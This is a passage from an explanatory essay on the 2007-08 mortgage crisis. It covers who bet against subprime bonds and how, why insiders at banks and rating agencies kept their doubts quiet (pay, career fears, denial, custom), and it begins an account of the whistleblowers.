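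Burry agreed on his first trades with Deutsche Bank in May 2005 and completed them in early June, before the industry had settled on a standard contract. He eventually bought protection on about $1.8 billion of mortgage bonds and $6.6 billion of corporate debt, including the debt of Countrywide, Washington Mutual and AIG. Foote and colleagues put Scion's profits at almost $1 billion.

John Paulson made far more money while knowing less about the loans. He had specialized in the shares of merging companies, and neither he nor his colleague Paolo Pellegrini had ever traded a mortgage. The best-known account of their bet is Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Greatest Trade Ever*, which Foote and colleagues quote. Pellegrini and Paulson found that national house prices, adjusted for inflation, had risen 1.4 percent a year from 1975 to 2000 and more than 7 percent a year over the next five years. They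 concluded that prices would have to fall almost 40 percent to return to their trend. The two growth rates alone imply a fall of about 24 percent, so the larger figure must depend on how they drew the trend line. Either fall would have been worse than Lehman's meltdown scenario.

Paulson bought billions of dollars of protection in 2006 and 2007 and made $15 billion. Part of the bet went through Goldman's Abacus CDO, where Paulson bet against the bonds and the German bank IKB and the Dutch bank ABN Amro took the other side. The Securities and Exchange Commission later charged Goldman with fraud for failing to disclose properly that Paulson had helped choose the bonds. Bear Stearns had turned down Paulson's deals, according to Naked Capitalism's *Paulson Denies Culpability in Crisis, Yet Even Bear Turned Down His Deals* (2011). Paulson told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the Federal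 Reserve had exercised very little oversight of mortgage lending.

Steve Eisman knew subprime lending much better than either man. As a stock analyst in the early 1990s, he had covered the first subprime lender to sell shares to the public, according to WBUR's *The Big Short* (2010), an extract from Michael Lewis's book. Eisman never worked for a lender, but he had watched an earlier generation of them fail. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had paid $10,000 as a young analyst for access to a Moody's database, according to Morain's summary of the interview in *Memorandum for the Record* (2010). He said he learned from the data that subprime borrowers were repaying their loans so quickly that lenders would have to take large write-offs.

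Eisman's view of the 2000s boom came from the same habit of asking who was refinancing. He told the commission that while refinancing was easy, losses were lower than lenders had expected, so they relaxed their standards. Losses would surge once refinancing stopped.

Eisman did not buy his first swap until October 2006, three months after national house prices peaked. His fund, FrontPoint, entered the market after Lippmann explained the swaps to him that spring. Eisman bought more protection in December and again in February 2007. His experience helped him choose which bonds to bet against. He looked for pools with many loans from California and Florida and little proof of income. He also noticed that protection on bonds from Long Beach cost twice as much as protection on bonds from its owner, Washington Mutual. He thought the loans were equally bad, so he bought the cheaper protection.

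Charles Ledley and Jamie Mai, two investors in their early thirties, started outside the industry with just over $100,000. Before they bet against mortgages, they had turned that money into more than $15 million by betting on events that others thought extremely unlikely, according to WAMC's *How a Few Made Millions Betting Against the Market* (2010). They were therefore used to bets that usually lose a little money and occasionally make a lot.

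### Lippmann's bet inside Deutsche Bank

Lippmann was a core insider. His desk at Deutsche Bank traded mortgage bonds and CDOs, and he managed the risk of the new CDOs that the bank was preparing to sell. In the fall of 2005 he asked for permission to bet against $1 billion of mortgage bonds on the bank's behalf.

Eugene Xu, an analyst at Lippmann's bank, had given him data on subprime defaults by region. The default rate was 7 percent where house prices had risen 13 percent, and 28 percent where they had risen only 4 percent. Lippmann concluded that slower price growth would be enough to damage the BBB bonds, even if prices didn't fall. He told the Senate subcommittee that his case depended on house prices and not on the quality of the loans. Analysts at another bank published the same pattern the following April, when they compared Greeley with Bakersfield, so his advantage came more from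 his conclusion than from having the data.

Lippmann's superiors were reluctant to approve the trade because they expected mortgage securities to gain value, but they did so in November 2005. As the position grew to $2 billion in 2006, they complained about the premiums, which came to $20 million that year. They wanted him to cover the cost and to show that other people would make the same bet. Lippmann spent much of the year persuading hedge funds to buy protection through his desk, which earned about $200 million from these trades. A bank employee without that income might well have lost the position before it paid off, even with a good argument.

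The hedge fund Magnetar may have paid for its bet differently. It bought the lowest tranches of CDOs, which few others wanted, and bet against higher tranches, according to ProPublica's *U.S. Senate Investigation Gives New Details on Magnetar*. A low tranche pays a high return until losses arrive, and that income can cover the premiums on the bet. Lippmann called the strategy "a bit devious." Magnetar denied that it had taken a pessimistic view of the market or planned to bet against housing.

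Lippmann's emails show he was confident but not certain. In August 2006 he wrote that "this stuff has a real chance of massively blowing up." He also called individual bonds "crap" and "pigs," though he later told the subcommittee that such language was often a bargaining tactic. But he sent some of the emails to colleagues, or to clients he was helping to bet against the bonds, with whom he had no price to bargain over.

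At a meeting of senior Deutsche Bank executives in London in late February or early March 2007, Lippmann was, by his own account, the only person who argued for a larger bet. The others thought prices might soon recover. They let him keep his position, and the bank kept its other mortgage investments. His bet reached $5 billion and earned about $1.5 billion. The bank's mortgage investments had a face value of $128 billion. Even with his profit, the bank lost about $4.5 billion on mortgages in 2007.

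The bank also kept selling what Lippmann was betting against. In March 2007 it issued a $1.1 billion CDO called Gemstone 7, with nearly a third of its assets in bonds from Fremont, Long Beach and New Century. Lippmann's desk helped select those bonds and did not object to them, although he was advising some clients to bet against them. The bank could not find buyers for $400 million of Gemstone. The eight investors who bought the rest lost almost all the money they put in, and nobody had told them what Lippmann, the bank's chief CDO trader, thought of the assets.

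### Goldman Sachs and AIG

Goldman Sachs bet against mortgages late, after first betting on them. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the bank put together 93 mortgage securitizations and 27 CDOs, worth about $100 billion, in 2006 and 2007. In late 2006 it was trying to reduce its own holdings. It designed a $2 billion CDO, Hudson Mezzanine, to pass on the risk of $1.2 billion of ABX positions and to bet against another $800 million of mortgage bonds. Yet in December, with Hudson complete, the mortgage department calculated that it was still $6 billion net long, meaning its bets on rising prices exceeded its bets on falling ones by that amount.

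By February 2007 Goldman was $10 billion net short. House prices had already been falling for months, so it did not need to forecast their peak to make this change. Its mortgage staff could see the market weakening in the firm's own accounts, which held loans whose borrowers were defaulting almost at once. The firm had largely stopped buying subprime pools by bidding too little for them. Goldman later closed much of the short position to secure its profits, then rebuilt it.

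Eisman thought Goldman had changed sides in April 2007, but Burry noticed it moving toward his side in December 2006, and the bank's internal figures support Burry's date. Burry also accuses Goldman of having tried to scare other people out of the trade in the spring of 2007 so that it could buy their protection cheaply. He is not impartial, since he had been fighting with the bank over prices, but he quotes an email in which Michael Swenson, a Goldman executive, wrote, "We should start killing the shorts in the street."

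Goldman's chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, later summed up the result in an email: "We lost money, then made more than we lost because of shorts." Some of the bank's clients were on the losing side. In its release on the Senate findings, the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee accused Goldman of designing and selling CDOs in ways that created conflicts of interest with its clients.

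AIG Financial Products, the insurer's unit that sold swaps, did much less about its doubts. Lippmann wrote in an August 2006 email that Deutsche Bank had placed all its deals with AIG for a time in 2005. He also wrote that AIG had left the market in March 2006 after talking to him and the bank's researchers. Eisman dates the decision to leave to 2005. Lippmann says he spent about 200 hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade AIG to go further and buy protection itself.

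AIG stopped selling new protection but left its existing swaps in place. Refusing new business cost only the premiums it would have earned, while hedging the old swaps would have meant paying for protection and explaining to shareholders why the company suddenly needed it. People at AIG could have thought new CDOs too risky and still believed that the old ones would never lose money.

While negotiating with other banks in 2005, Burry learned that AIG did not have to provide collateral on its swaps as long as its own credit rating was AA or better. In emails to his staff that April, he suggested that a downgrade could therefore start a run on AIG, because it would face demands for collateral it had never needed to provide.

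AIG's withdrawal also changed who held the risk. Eisman told the commission that banks first looked for other insurers, including Ambac and MBIA, which were too small to replace AIG. The banks then kept the senior tranches themselves rather than create fewer CDOs, and used the AAA rating to justify it.

### Were insiders the biggest losers?

Foote and colleagues argue that insiders were the biggest losers of the crisis and outsiders the biggest winners. They cite a list of mortgage losses up to June 18, 2008, with Citigroup, UBS and Merrill Lynch at the top. All three banks had kept senior CDO tranches.

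| Firm | Loss |
|---|---|
| Citigroup | $42.9 billion |
| UBS | $38.2 billion |
| Merrill Lynch | $37.1 billion |
| HSBC | $19.5 billion |
| IKB | $15.9 billion |
| Royal Bank of Scotland | $15.2 billion |
| Bank of America | $15.1 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | $14.1 billion |
| JPMorgan Chase | $9.8 billion |
| Credit Suisse | $9.6 billion |

Six of the ten (Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, HSBC, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan) both packaged subprime loans and owned companies that made them. Bear Stearns is missing from the list only because JPMorgan had already taken it over. If these firms had understood what they were selling, they would hardly have kept so much of it. The list is strong evidence against the popular story that the industry as a whole passed its bad bonds to others.

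IKB, an investor based in Düsseldorf, is the exception that fits the popular story. When Eisman first asked Lippmann who was buying the bonds, Lippmann answered "Düsseldorf." A firm of that kind lost more than Morgan Stanley did.

Deutsche Bank shows why such totals reveal little about individuals. It is 14th on the full version of the list, with a loss of $7.6 billion, yet one of its employees saw the crash coming and had been telling his superiors so for more than a year. The bank's total doesn't reflect his view because he controlled only a small part of its money.

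The other half of the claim is right about the biggest winner, Paulson, who made ten times what Lippmann did, but it leaves out too many of the other winners. Goldman was as much a part of the mortgage industry as any firm on the list, yet it doesn't appear among its 20 biggest losers. Eisman had studied subprime lenders for years but needed Lippmann, a Deutsche Bank trader, to show him how to bet against their loans. Lippmann began his own bet months after Burry but well before Eisman.

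Paulson's advantage may have been partly that he ran his own fund and could bet billions of dollars on the strength of a chart of house prices, although even he had trouble raising the money. One potential investor, quoted by Zuckerman, was put off because a merger specialist suddenly had strong opinions about housing, when the most respected mortgage investors were far more optimistic. At Deutsche Bank, by contrast, several executives had to approve a bet that implied their own investments were bad. Profits therefore depended on how much money people were allowed to risk as well as what they understood.

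### Why the bets did not correct prices

The premium for protection on mortgage bonds fell for most of 2006. It should rise when enough investors buy protection, so that everyone else can see the risk. Burry had almost finished buying by February, when borrowers were defaulting soon after purchase at record levels, and the premium kept falling afterward.

CDOs were the main reason. CDOs built from swaps took the other side of the bets that Burry and Lippmann's clients were making. New CDOs doubled from $251 billion in 2005 to $521 billion in 2006. Lippmann wrote in June 2006 that two to four new investors a day were asking him about the bet, but that prices were flat because the "cdo machine" had not slowed. CDOs also bought many of each other's hardest-to-sell tranches. By 2007 they were buying 67 percent of the riskier ones, up from 36 percent in 2004. An executive at Paulson's firm wrote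 in January 2007 that everyone who created CDOs had an incentive to keep going, while ordinary investors lacked the tools to act before the losses came.

Even without CDOs, the people who knew most might not have been able to correct prices. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, a 1997 article by two economists who were thinking of traders in general. Arbitrage here means buying what is too cheap or selling what is too expensive until the price is right. Most people who specialize in this use other people's money, and their investors cannot easily judge a trade, so they judge the manager by recent results. Shleifer and Vishny write the money a fund has left as

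*F*₂ = *F*₁ − *aD*₁(1 − *p*₂/*p*₁)

Here *F*₁ is the fund's starting money, *D*₁ is the amount it put into the cheap asset, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the asset's price before and after, and *a* measures how strongly investors react to a loss. Suppose a fund has $100 million and puts $40 million into an asset whose price then falls by a quarter. The fund loses $10 million. If *a* is 1, investors withdraw nothing and the fund has $90 million left. If *a* is 3, they withdraw another $20 million, leaving $70 million. The fund may then have to sell when the low price makes the trade most attractive. A manager who foresees this will make a smaller bet from the start.

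The cheap asset in Burry's case was protection against mortgage defaults. In the summer of 2005 he tried to raise a separate fund for the bet, called Milton's Opus, but failed, and the institutions he had approached made the bet themselves. The next year went almost exactly as the theory predicts. The banks that had sold him the swaps also estimated their value, and he fought with Goldman and Morgan Stanley over estimates he considered absurd. Many of his investors wanted their money back.

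Burry put the mortgage swaps in a "side pocket," an account from which investors cannot withdraw until the manager sells the asset, and investors threatened to sue. He cut salaries, laid off staff, closed an office in Hong Kong and considered liquidating the whole fund in December 2006, shortly before the bet began to pay. The side pocket let him keep the mortgage swaps, but he still had to raise cash, so he sold protection on billions of dollars of corporate debt. For many of those contracts he received less than a tenth of a cent on the dollar. He estimates that the sales cost his fund billions in later gains.

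Burry's investors may have been reasonable to doubt him. He says he had never told them much about what he was doing, in case it frightened them. To outsiders, a manager who is early looks the same as one who is wrong, because both report losses and dispute the prices.

Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier describe a different obstacle in their 2003 article *Bubbles and Crashes*. In their model, traders discover at different times that an asset is overpriced, and none of them knows how many others have found out. No single trader can burst the bubble, and it lasts until enough of them have sold. Someone who sells early gives up the gains that are still to come, so a trader who is certain that the price is too high may rationally keep the asset as long as

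*h* × *β* < *g* − *r*

Here *h* is the chance that the bubble bursts within a year, *β* is the share of the price that would then be lost, *g* is the yearly growth in the price and *r* is the return on a safe investment. If the price is growing 10 percent a year, a safe investment returns 4 percent and a crash would cut the price by 30 percent, investors can expect to earn more by holding than by selling until the chance of a crash reaches 20 percent a year. Prices can therefore keep rising even when every professional in the market knows they are too high.

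The theory explains the timing of the collapse fairly well. Traders can learn from public news that others are about to sell, and they did so from the first lender failures of early 2007. The value of Burry's swaps rose sharply that June, after Goldman and other banks had taken the same side of the trade. On July 17, Eisman invited anyone interested to a conference call about the market, and he says at least 500 people listened.

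The model explains the insiders' behavior less well. Traders in the model know about the bubble and plan to leave before it bursts, but the executives who overruled Lippmann in London thought the fall in prices might be temporary. The managers whose home purchases Cheng and colleagues studied did not sell near the peak either. Some people in the business had a simpler reason to carry on. A bank earned $5 million to $10 million in fees for each CDO it created, whatever happened to the bonds later. In August 2006, Lippmann explained that Deutsche Bank was still taking on risk it wanted to get rid of because "we like the fees" and there was a budget to make.

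## Why people with doubts kept them private

Greg Lippmann told hedge funds that mortgage bonds would fail, but his bank gave no such warning to the investors who bought its Gemstone CDO. Every hedge fund he persuaded brought his desk business, while warning Gemstone's buyers could have cost the bank a $1.1 billion deal. Most people with doubts had no clients like these hedge funds and gained nothing by sharing their views.

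### A condition for speaking up

Someone who considers only money and career will speak up if

*p* × *V* + *R* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that speaking changes what the firm does, *V* is what that change is worth to the speaker, *R* is any reward for speaking, and *C* is the expected harm to the speaker's career and pay. *V* depends on how likely the speaker thinks a crash is, because changing course avoids losses only if the crash comes.

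Suppose a junior analyst earns $150,000 a year and would lose a year's pay if the firm collapsed. If the analyst tries to change the firm's course, the attempt has a 1 percent chance of working and a 20 percent chance of costing the analyst the same amount. A senior executive owns $30 million in shares that a crash would wipe out. If the executive tries, the attempt has a 30 percent chance of working and a 25 percent chance of costing the executive a job worth $8 million. Neither gets a reward for trying.

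| | Junior analyst | Senior executive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from speaking if a crash is certain | $1,500 | $9 million |
| Expected gain if a crash has a 50 percent chance | $750 | $4.5 million |
| Expected gain if a crash has a 5 percent chance | $75 | $450,000 |
| Expected cost of speaking | $30,000 | $2 million |

The executive should speak up once the chance of a crash exceeds about 22 percent. The analyst should keep quiet even if a crash is certain, unless someone offers a reward of at least $28,500. At Lehman's 5 percent, both would stay silent. A junior employee's silence is therefore poor evidence of what they believed, while an executive's silence suggests they either thought a crash was unlikely or didn't expect to change anything.

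Conscience can change the result. An analyst who cares about the pension funds buying the bonds has a higher *V*, and one who would feel ashamed to stay silent benefits from speaking even if nobody listens. Some people spoke up to their own detriment, so the condition cannot be the full explanation.

### Pay

A bank that pays yearly bonuses based on deal volume rewards silence while the boom lasts. Suppose a banker with a $300,000 yearly bonus expects a crash in two years. Speaking up puts $600,000 at risk. A banker who stays silent may still lose the job in the crash, but will have collected both bonuses by then, and the bank will probably not ask for them back.

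Rating agencies had a more direct conflict of interest, because the banks that created the bonds also paid for the ratings. Moody's chief credit officer told the Senate subcommittee that banks commonly approached several agencies and hired the most lenient. The agencies charged from $50,000 to more than $1 million to rate a mortgage security or CDO, according to a memorandum for the subcommittee's April 2010 hearing, part of *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Standard & Poor's revenue from rating such products rose from $184 million in 2002 to $561 million in 2007, when it made up nearly half of the firm's ratings revenue.

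Because rating agencies competed for business, Standard & Poor's could lose a fee to Moody's or Fitch if it refused to rate a tranche AAA. Investors would still see an AAA rating on the bond, so the refusal might do little to protect them.

The hearing exhibits include many internal messages about the pressure to keep business. In May 2004 a Standard & Poor's employee reported losing a "huge" mortgage deal to Moody's because Standard & Poor's had demanded much more protection against losses. That August a colleague wrote about a meeting to discuss adjusting the criteria for CDOs of real estate assets "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals." In March 2005 another employee complained that an improved ratings model could have come out months earlier if the staff had not needed to "massage" the numbers for subprime and other risky loans "to preserve market share."

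Rating analysts faced pressure from both banks and their own employers. In May 2006 a UBS banker who had heard about stricter criteria told Standard & Poor's that the criteria would "kill your resi biz," meaning its residential mortgage business, and might force UBS to use only Moody's and Fitch. The subcommittee's final report found that analysts risked being fired if they lost lucrative business, according to Truthout's *Big Profits Drove Faulty Ratings at Moody's, S&P*.

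Some employees objected in writing, but only to colleagues. Computerworld New Zealand's *Bank email archives thrown open in financial crash report* quotes a Standard & Poor's employee named Parisi, who warned in 2005 that "screwing with criteria to 'get the deal'" put the whole company at risk.

Others kept what they knew about the loans inside the firm. In September 2006 a managing director at Standard & Poor's reported to colleagues that the head of the group monitoring existing ratings was seeing losses of around 50 percent on individual loans. The managing director would have loved to publish the data but thought it was "maybe too much of a powder keg." Bondholders could have used that figure to estimate their own losses. In December a colleague called the CDO market a monster that the rating agencies kept making bigger, and hoped they would all be "wealthy and retired by the time this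 house of cards falters." The following April an analyst wrote about CDOs from a manager called Vertical, "Deals likely not to perform." Standard & Poor's and Moody's rated Vertical's new CDO anyway, and it defaulted about six months later.

These messages are good evidence that some people at the agencies had doubts they did not share with investors, but weaker evidence that pay was the reason. The remark about being wealthy and retired may have been a joke at the end of a technical discussion, and the managing director didn't explain who the data would have upset.

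Citigroup is a useful comparison because its risk managers' pay did not depend on the profits, revenues or volumes of its businesses, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010). Prince, the bank's former chief executive, said that when he took over in 2003, he made the chief risk officer report directly to him instead of through those businesses. Yet Citigroup lost more on mortgages than any other bank. Prince had an interest in presenting his reforms well, but if pay alone had kept people quiet, a bank organized this way should have heard more warnings, or at least heeded them earlier.

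### Careers

Even someone whose pay is safe has a reputation to lose. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) uses an economic model to argue that managers may sensibly ignore private information and copy other managers to protect their reputation.

In a simple model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Each is either smart, with useful information, or dumb, with worthless information, and neither knows which type he is. Employers judge them by their choices and by what happens afterwards. Smart managers tend to see the same evidence, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

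Suppose half of all managers are smart, and that the smart ones all see the same evidence, which is right 80 percent of the time. Dumb managers do no better than a coin toss. The first manager buys mortgage bonds. The table shows how likely an employer will then think it is that the second manager is smart, if the employer assumes that both managers acted on their own evidence.

| Second manager's choice | Boom continues | Market crashes |
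|---|---|---|
| Buys as well | 65 percent | 46 percent |
| Stays out and warns others | 13 percent | 53 percent |

The estimated chance that a manager is smart falls from 50 percent to 46 if the manager is wrong along with everyone else, but to 13 percent if the manager is wrong alone. The first drop is small because two smart people could have seen the same misleading evidence. Being right alone is also worth less to a manager's reputation than being right with others, because smart managers never disagree in this example, so a disagreement means at least one of the two is dumb. A manager who cares only about reputation should therefore buy unless the chance of a crash is above 88 percent.

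Employers who understand this will learn nothing from the second manager's purchase, and neither will other investors, although to a casual observer the two managers will seem to agree that the bonds are good.

Scharfstein and Stein thought their result required smart managers to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this is true only in a special case. Suppose that the boom has a 60 percent chance of continuing and that the two managers' information is unrelated. The first manager gets good news and buys. The second gets equally reliable bad news, which cancels out the good news and leaves the chance at 60 percent. A manager who wants to be right as often as possible will buy. But if the boom would bring a gain of 10 percent and a crash a loss of 30 percent, the average result of buying is

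0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 percent

The manager chooses what is more likely to look right, and the client loses money on average. Senior CDO tranches fit this pattern well because they would probably pay in full but could lose everything in a crash.

John Paulson met the same reasoning when a potential client distrusted him because the best-known mortgage investors disagreed with him. The client took a lone opinion as a sign of poor judgment.

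The standard example of herding on Wall Street is a remark Prince made to the *Financial Times* in July 2007. He said that while the music played, "you've got to get up and dance," and that Citigroup was still dancing. The press reports collected in Popik's *We have to dance until the music stops* show that he was talking about loans for corporate buyouts, not mortgages. He also voiced his doubts openly, saying in the same interview that things would be "complicated" when the music stopped. CNNMoney nonetheless presents the remark as indifference to a credit boom that was getting out of control.

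Prince later told the inquiry commission that Citigroup could have lost market share or important employees if it had pulled back, according to Credit Writedowns' *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behaviour drives out prudent*. Those losses from acting alone would have hurt the business, so even a chief executive with no concern for his own reputation would have had to consider them.

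Prince said he had no doubts about mortgages. He told the commission that if someone had informed him of $40 billion of AAA-rated securities on a $2 trillion balance sheet, it would not "in any way have excited my attention," as HousingWire reports. He apologized that his management team "could not see the unprecedented market collapse that lay before us," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two former Citigroup executives apologize for crisis and bailout*. His account is self-serving, but it matches what investigators found at UBS, where managers also trusted the AAA rating. Although many others had made the same mistake, he lost his job in November 2007, after Citigroup announced $11 billion in new write-downs.

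### Denial

People can also keep quiet because they have talked themselves out of their doubts. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) asks when this spreads between colleagues. In his model, everyone in a group sees the same bad news, and each person can accept it or find a reason to dismiss it. Dismissing it brings some comfort, because people enjoy looking forward to a good future and dread a bad one, but it also leads to bad decisions.

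Suppose a banker has $1 million of savings in their bank's shares, and dismissing bad news costs them $50,000 through poor decisions, such as buying more shares. Suppose also that the comfort of not thinking about a loss is worth a tenth of that loss to them.

| | Banker's loss | Value of the comfort | Banker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky CDOs, colleagues accept the news | $200,000 | $20,000 | Accept it |
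| Risky CDOs, colleagues dismiss it | $800,000 | $80,000 | Dismiss it |
| Ordinary loans, colleagues accept the news | $600,000 | $60,000 | Dismiss it |
| Ordinary loans, colleagues dismiss it | $300,000 | $30,000 | Accept it |

If a bank holds risky CDOs, colleagues who dismiss bad news about them keep buying more, which makes the eventual loss much larger. A larger loss is harder to face, so each banker has more reason to dismiss the news too. Bénabou calls this spread of denial "Mutually Assured Delusion."

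If the bank makes ordinary loans that stay profitable in a mild recession, colleagues who dismiss bad news keep working hard, while those who accept it may lose heart. The first group's optimism reduces the banker's loss, so the banker finds the truth easier to face and has less reason to join them in denial.

Bénabou gives a condition for when a group could settle into either realism or denial:

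(1 − *q*)(*θ*ᴴ − *θ*ᴸ) < (1 − *α*)(−*θ*ᴸ)

Here *q* is the chance of a good outcome before any news arrives, *θ*ᴴ and *θ*ᴸ are the project's values in good and bad conditions, and 1 − *α* is the share of each person's result that depends on other people. If *q* is 90 percent and the project gains 1 in good conditions and loses 1 in bad ones, the left side is 0.2. Both outcomes are then possible if more than a fifth of each person's result depends on colleagues and the value people place on comfort is neither too high nor too low. If the project is worth continuing even in bad conditions, the right side is negative, so the condition can't hold.

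The groups most at risk are therefore those with a new and complicated product that usually makes money but occasionally causes a disaster, and whose members cannot easily leave. Mortgage desks fit this description. Many Wall Street employees also had their savings in their employer's shares. Bénabou notes that employees held 30 percent of Bear Stearns's stock until the end.

Denial also spreads downward more easily than upward, because employees have more reason to adopt their leader's beliefs than the leader has to adopt theirs. A reckless chief executive can cost thousands of employees their jobs, while one deluded employee barely affects the chief executive. Once everyone has committed money, a colleague who brings up bad news mostly spoils their hopes, and they may refuse to listen. They would have been wise to agree on protections for dissenters beforehand, when they could still have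 acted on a warning.

Moody's chief risk officer described something similar in an October 2007 email to the company's chief executive. He wrote that bankers, issuers and investors constantly pressed their views on analysts, "all with reasonable arguments," and that "we 'drink the kool-aid.'" He listed this separately from the company's emphasis on market share. Analysts who came to believe a banker's argument no longer had doubts to keep private, even if they had listened because of the banker's fees.

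Denial is easy to confuse with hiding one's doubts. Bénabou argues that people who hide their beliefs out of fear should still act on them in private, for example with their own savings. But the securitization agents bought more second homes near the peak than comparable people did, which suggests that they were not hiding doubts about house prices.

The home purchases, however, could reflect either denial or an honest mistake. Lehman's analysts may have given a crash a 5 percent chance because that was their best reading of the evidence. Showing denial would require evidence that people discounted bad news more heavily than good news, as researchers have found in experiments. In one, people received evidence about how their IQ ranked against others'. They adjusted their beliefs less after bad news than after good, and some paid to avoid learning their exact score. In another, people who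 stood to gain from either a high or a low price predicted prices in their favor, even though they earned money for accuracy. These experiments make denial plausible on a mortgage desk, but they do not show how common it was there.

### Custom

A person might also say nothing because the subject never seems to come up. Gillian Tett, who covered capital markets for the *Financial Times* before the crisis, calls this "social silence," a term she took from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. People leave the subject alone because they regard it as dull, technical or somebody else's job, even though nobody forbids it. CounterPunch's *How Will Gillian Tett Connect With the Natives of the US Left?* (2011) quotes her as saying that labeling something "boring" is "the easiest way to hide it in plain sight."

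Tett had trained as an anthropologist and done fieldwork in Soviet Tajikistan. At a banking conference in Nice in 2005, she could not follow the speakers' technical language, according to the London Review of Books' review of her book *Fool's Gold*. The review says she and her team were the only mainstream journalists to cover credit derivatives in detail before the crisis. The jargon was apparently enough to keep most other reporters away.

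Tett found people inside the banks who knew little beyond their own part of the business. In Times Higher Education's *A plea for engagement*, she says that nobody who designed CDOs had any contact with the subprime borrowers whose payments supported them, and that almost every banker thought the new products were making finance safer. By 2005 many credit products were so complex that they never traded, and banks had to value them with models. Yet people in the industry kept describing the system as a nearly perfect free market. In the column reposted as *Gillian Tett on the "social silence"*, she writes that it is hard to believe such contradictions went unnoticed for so long.

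In a January 2007 message, a Standard & Poor's employee asked whether anyone could give "a crash course" on the hidden risks in CDOs of mortgage bonds, though the firm had been rating hundreds of CDOs a year. That same month, another employee was working on a Goldman deal backed by Fremont loans, which were performing badly, and asked whether they needed special treatment. A supervisor answered, "No, we don't treat their collateral any differently." A second supervisor said the analyst was "good to go" as long as the borrowers' credit scores were current. Neither supervisor threatened the analyst or claimed that the loans were good. The analyst's doubt was reasonable, but the normal procedure didn't provide for it. Standard & Poor's and Moody's rated the deal in March and had begun to downgrade it by the end of the year.

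Custom can keep people quiet even when they have no bonus at stake. Annelise Riles, an anthropologist at Cornell University who had done fieldwork on derivatives, later asked why academics like her had not done more to criticize the markets before the crash. The banks were not paying her to keep quiet, so fear of losing a bonus or a deal does not explain it, though professors also have reputations to protect.

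The messages about market share make it hard to accept Tett's stronger claim that the crisis had nothing to do with greed and was "a simple case of tunnel vision," as Somerset Webb puts it in *Gillian Tett on the real cause of the crash*. People at Standard & Poor's discussed at length how criteria affected revenue. The subject also came up in public, where many bankers ridiculed Tett's articles about it.

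People in the industry were also not entirely silent among themselves. Bank analysts published loss estimates, and lenders and investors debated CDOs openly in Boca Raton in 2005. Tett's explanation better accounts for why departments failed to tell each other certain things, and why journalists, academics and politicians never asked certain questions.

### How to tell the causes apart

Each cause leaves somewhat different traces.

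| Cause | What one would expect to find | Evidence from the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Private messages gloomier than public ratings, and more warnings from people with safe pay | Messages at Standard & Poor's fit; Citigroup's risk managers do not |
| Career fears | Doubters who speak anonymously, or as soon as others have spoken | Little beyond anecdotes |
| Denial | Private messages and personal investments as optimistic as public statements, most of all among people with the most to lose | The agents' home purchases and executives' retained shares fit, but so would an honest mistake |
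| Custom | Silence even among people with nothing to lose, and simple questions that nobody can answer | Anecdotes from Tett, Riles and Standard & Poor's |

Career fears are particularly hard to identify. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention studies in which stock analysts tended to make the same errors. The analysts could have been herding to protect their careers, but they could also have made the same errors because they used the same data. Mortgage analysts, for example, all relied on a history of house prices that contained no national decline.

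The best test would compare what the same person wrote privately, said publicly and did with their own money at the same time. The Senate's exhibits and the study of home purchases can't be combined to do this because they cover different people. The exhibits contain private messages from rating agencies, while the study covers people who packaged or bought mortgage securities. The subcommittee also chose its exhibits from millions of pages, so they prove that some people had doubts but can't be used to estimate what share of analysts did. Bénabou found case studies and official investigations that fit his account, but no formal study of self-serving beliefs across a whole firm or market.

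Even a well-documented decision can have several possible explanations. In July 2006 Standard & Poor's improved its model and concluded that new subprime bonds needed 40 percent more protection against losses, but it did not use the new model to retest bonds it had already rated. In the hearing memorandum, Senators Carl Levin and Tom Coburn, who led the subcommittee, suggested that the resulting downgrades might have upset banks and investors, which would suggest a financial motive. Employees at both big agencies blamed a shortage of staff. A Standard & Poor's employee had also questioned, in a 2005 discussion of CDO ratings, whether retesting old deals would be "the responsible thing to do to the market." It is also possible that managers did not want to know what the retests would show.

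Anonymous statements help somewhat, because their writers have less to fear. In September 2007 Moody's collected anonymous comments from its managing directors after a meeting with the chief executive. One director asked why the company had not foreseen that house prices would fall after rising. The director wrote that the company's errors made it look either bad at its job or as if "we sold our soul to the devil for revenue," or perhaps some of both.

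## What happened to those who spoke up

The Moody's director who wondered whether the company had sold its soul wrote anonymously. Four other people in the industry gave warnings under their own names and later became well known for them. They warned about bad loans, fraud or unsound ratings at their own firms, rather than predicting that house prices would fall and cause banks to fail. The best-known early warnings of a wider financial crisis came from economists at international institutions, who did not have access to loan files.

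| Person | Subject of the warning | First told | What the employer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Bowen, Citigroup | Defective mortgages that the bank bought and resold | Managers, from 2006 | Took away most of his staff |
| Alayne Fleischmann, JPMorgan Chase | One pool of bad loans | Managers, around the end of 2006 | Laid her off in 2008 |
| Eileen Foster, Countrywide | Fraud by the lender's own staff | Executives, from 2007 | Fired her in 2008, after Bank of America took over |
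| Eric Kolchinsky, Moody's | New CDO ratings based on outdated bond ratings | His manager, September 2007 | Moved him to another job, then suspended him in 2009 |

### Warnings inside the firm

Bowen was a chief underwriter in Citigroup's consumer lending group, which bought home loans from other lenders and resold many of them. In mid-2006 he discovered that more than 60 percent of these loans were defective, and by 2007 the share was above 80 percent, according to The American Prospect. A defective loan broke Citigroup's lending rules or lacked a required document, so the figure, like Clayton's failing grades, was not a forecast of default. Most of the loans were prime mortgages, which the bank sold to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and other investors, according to a Reuters story carried by EdgeProp.

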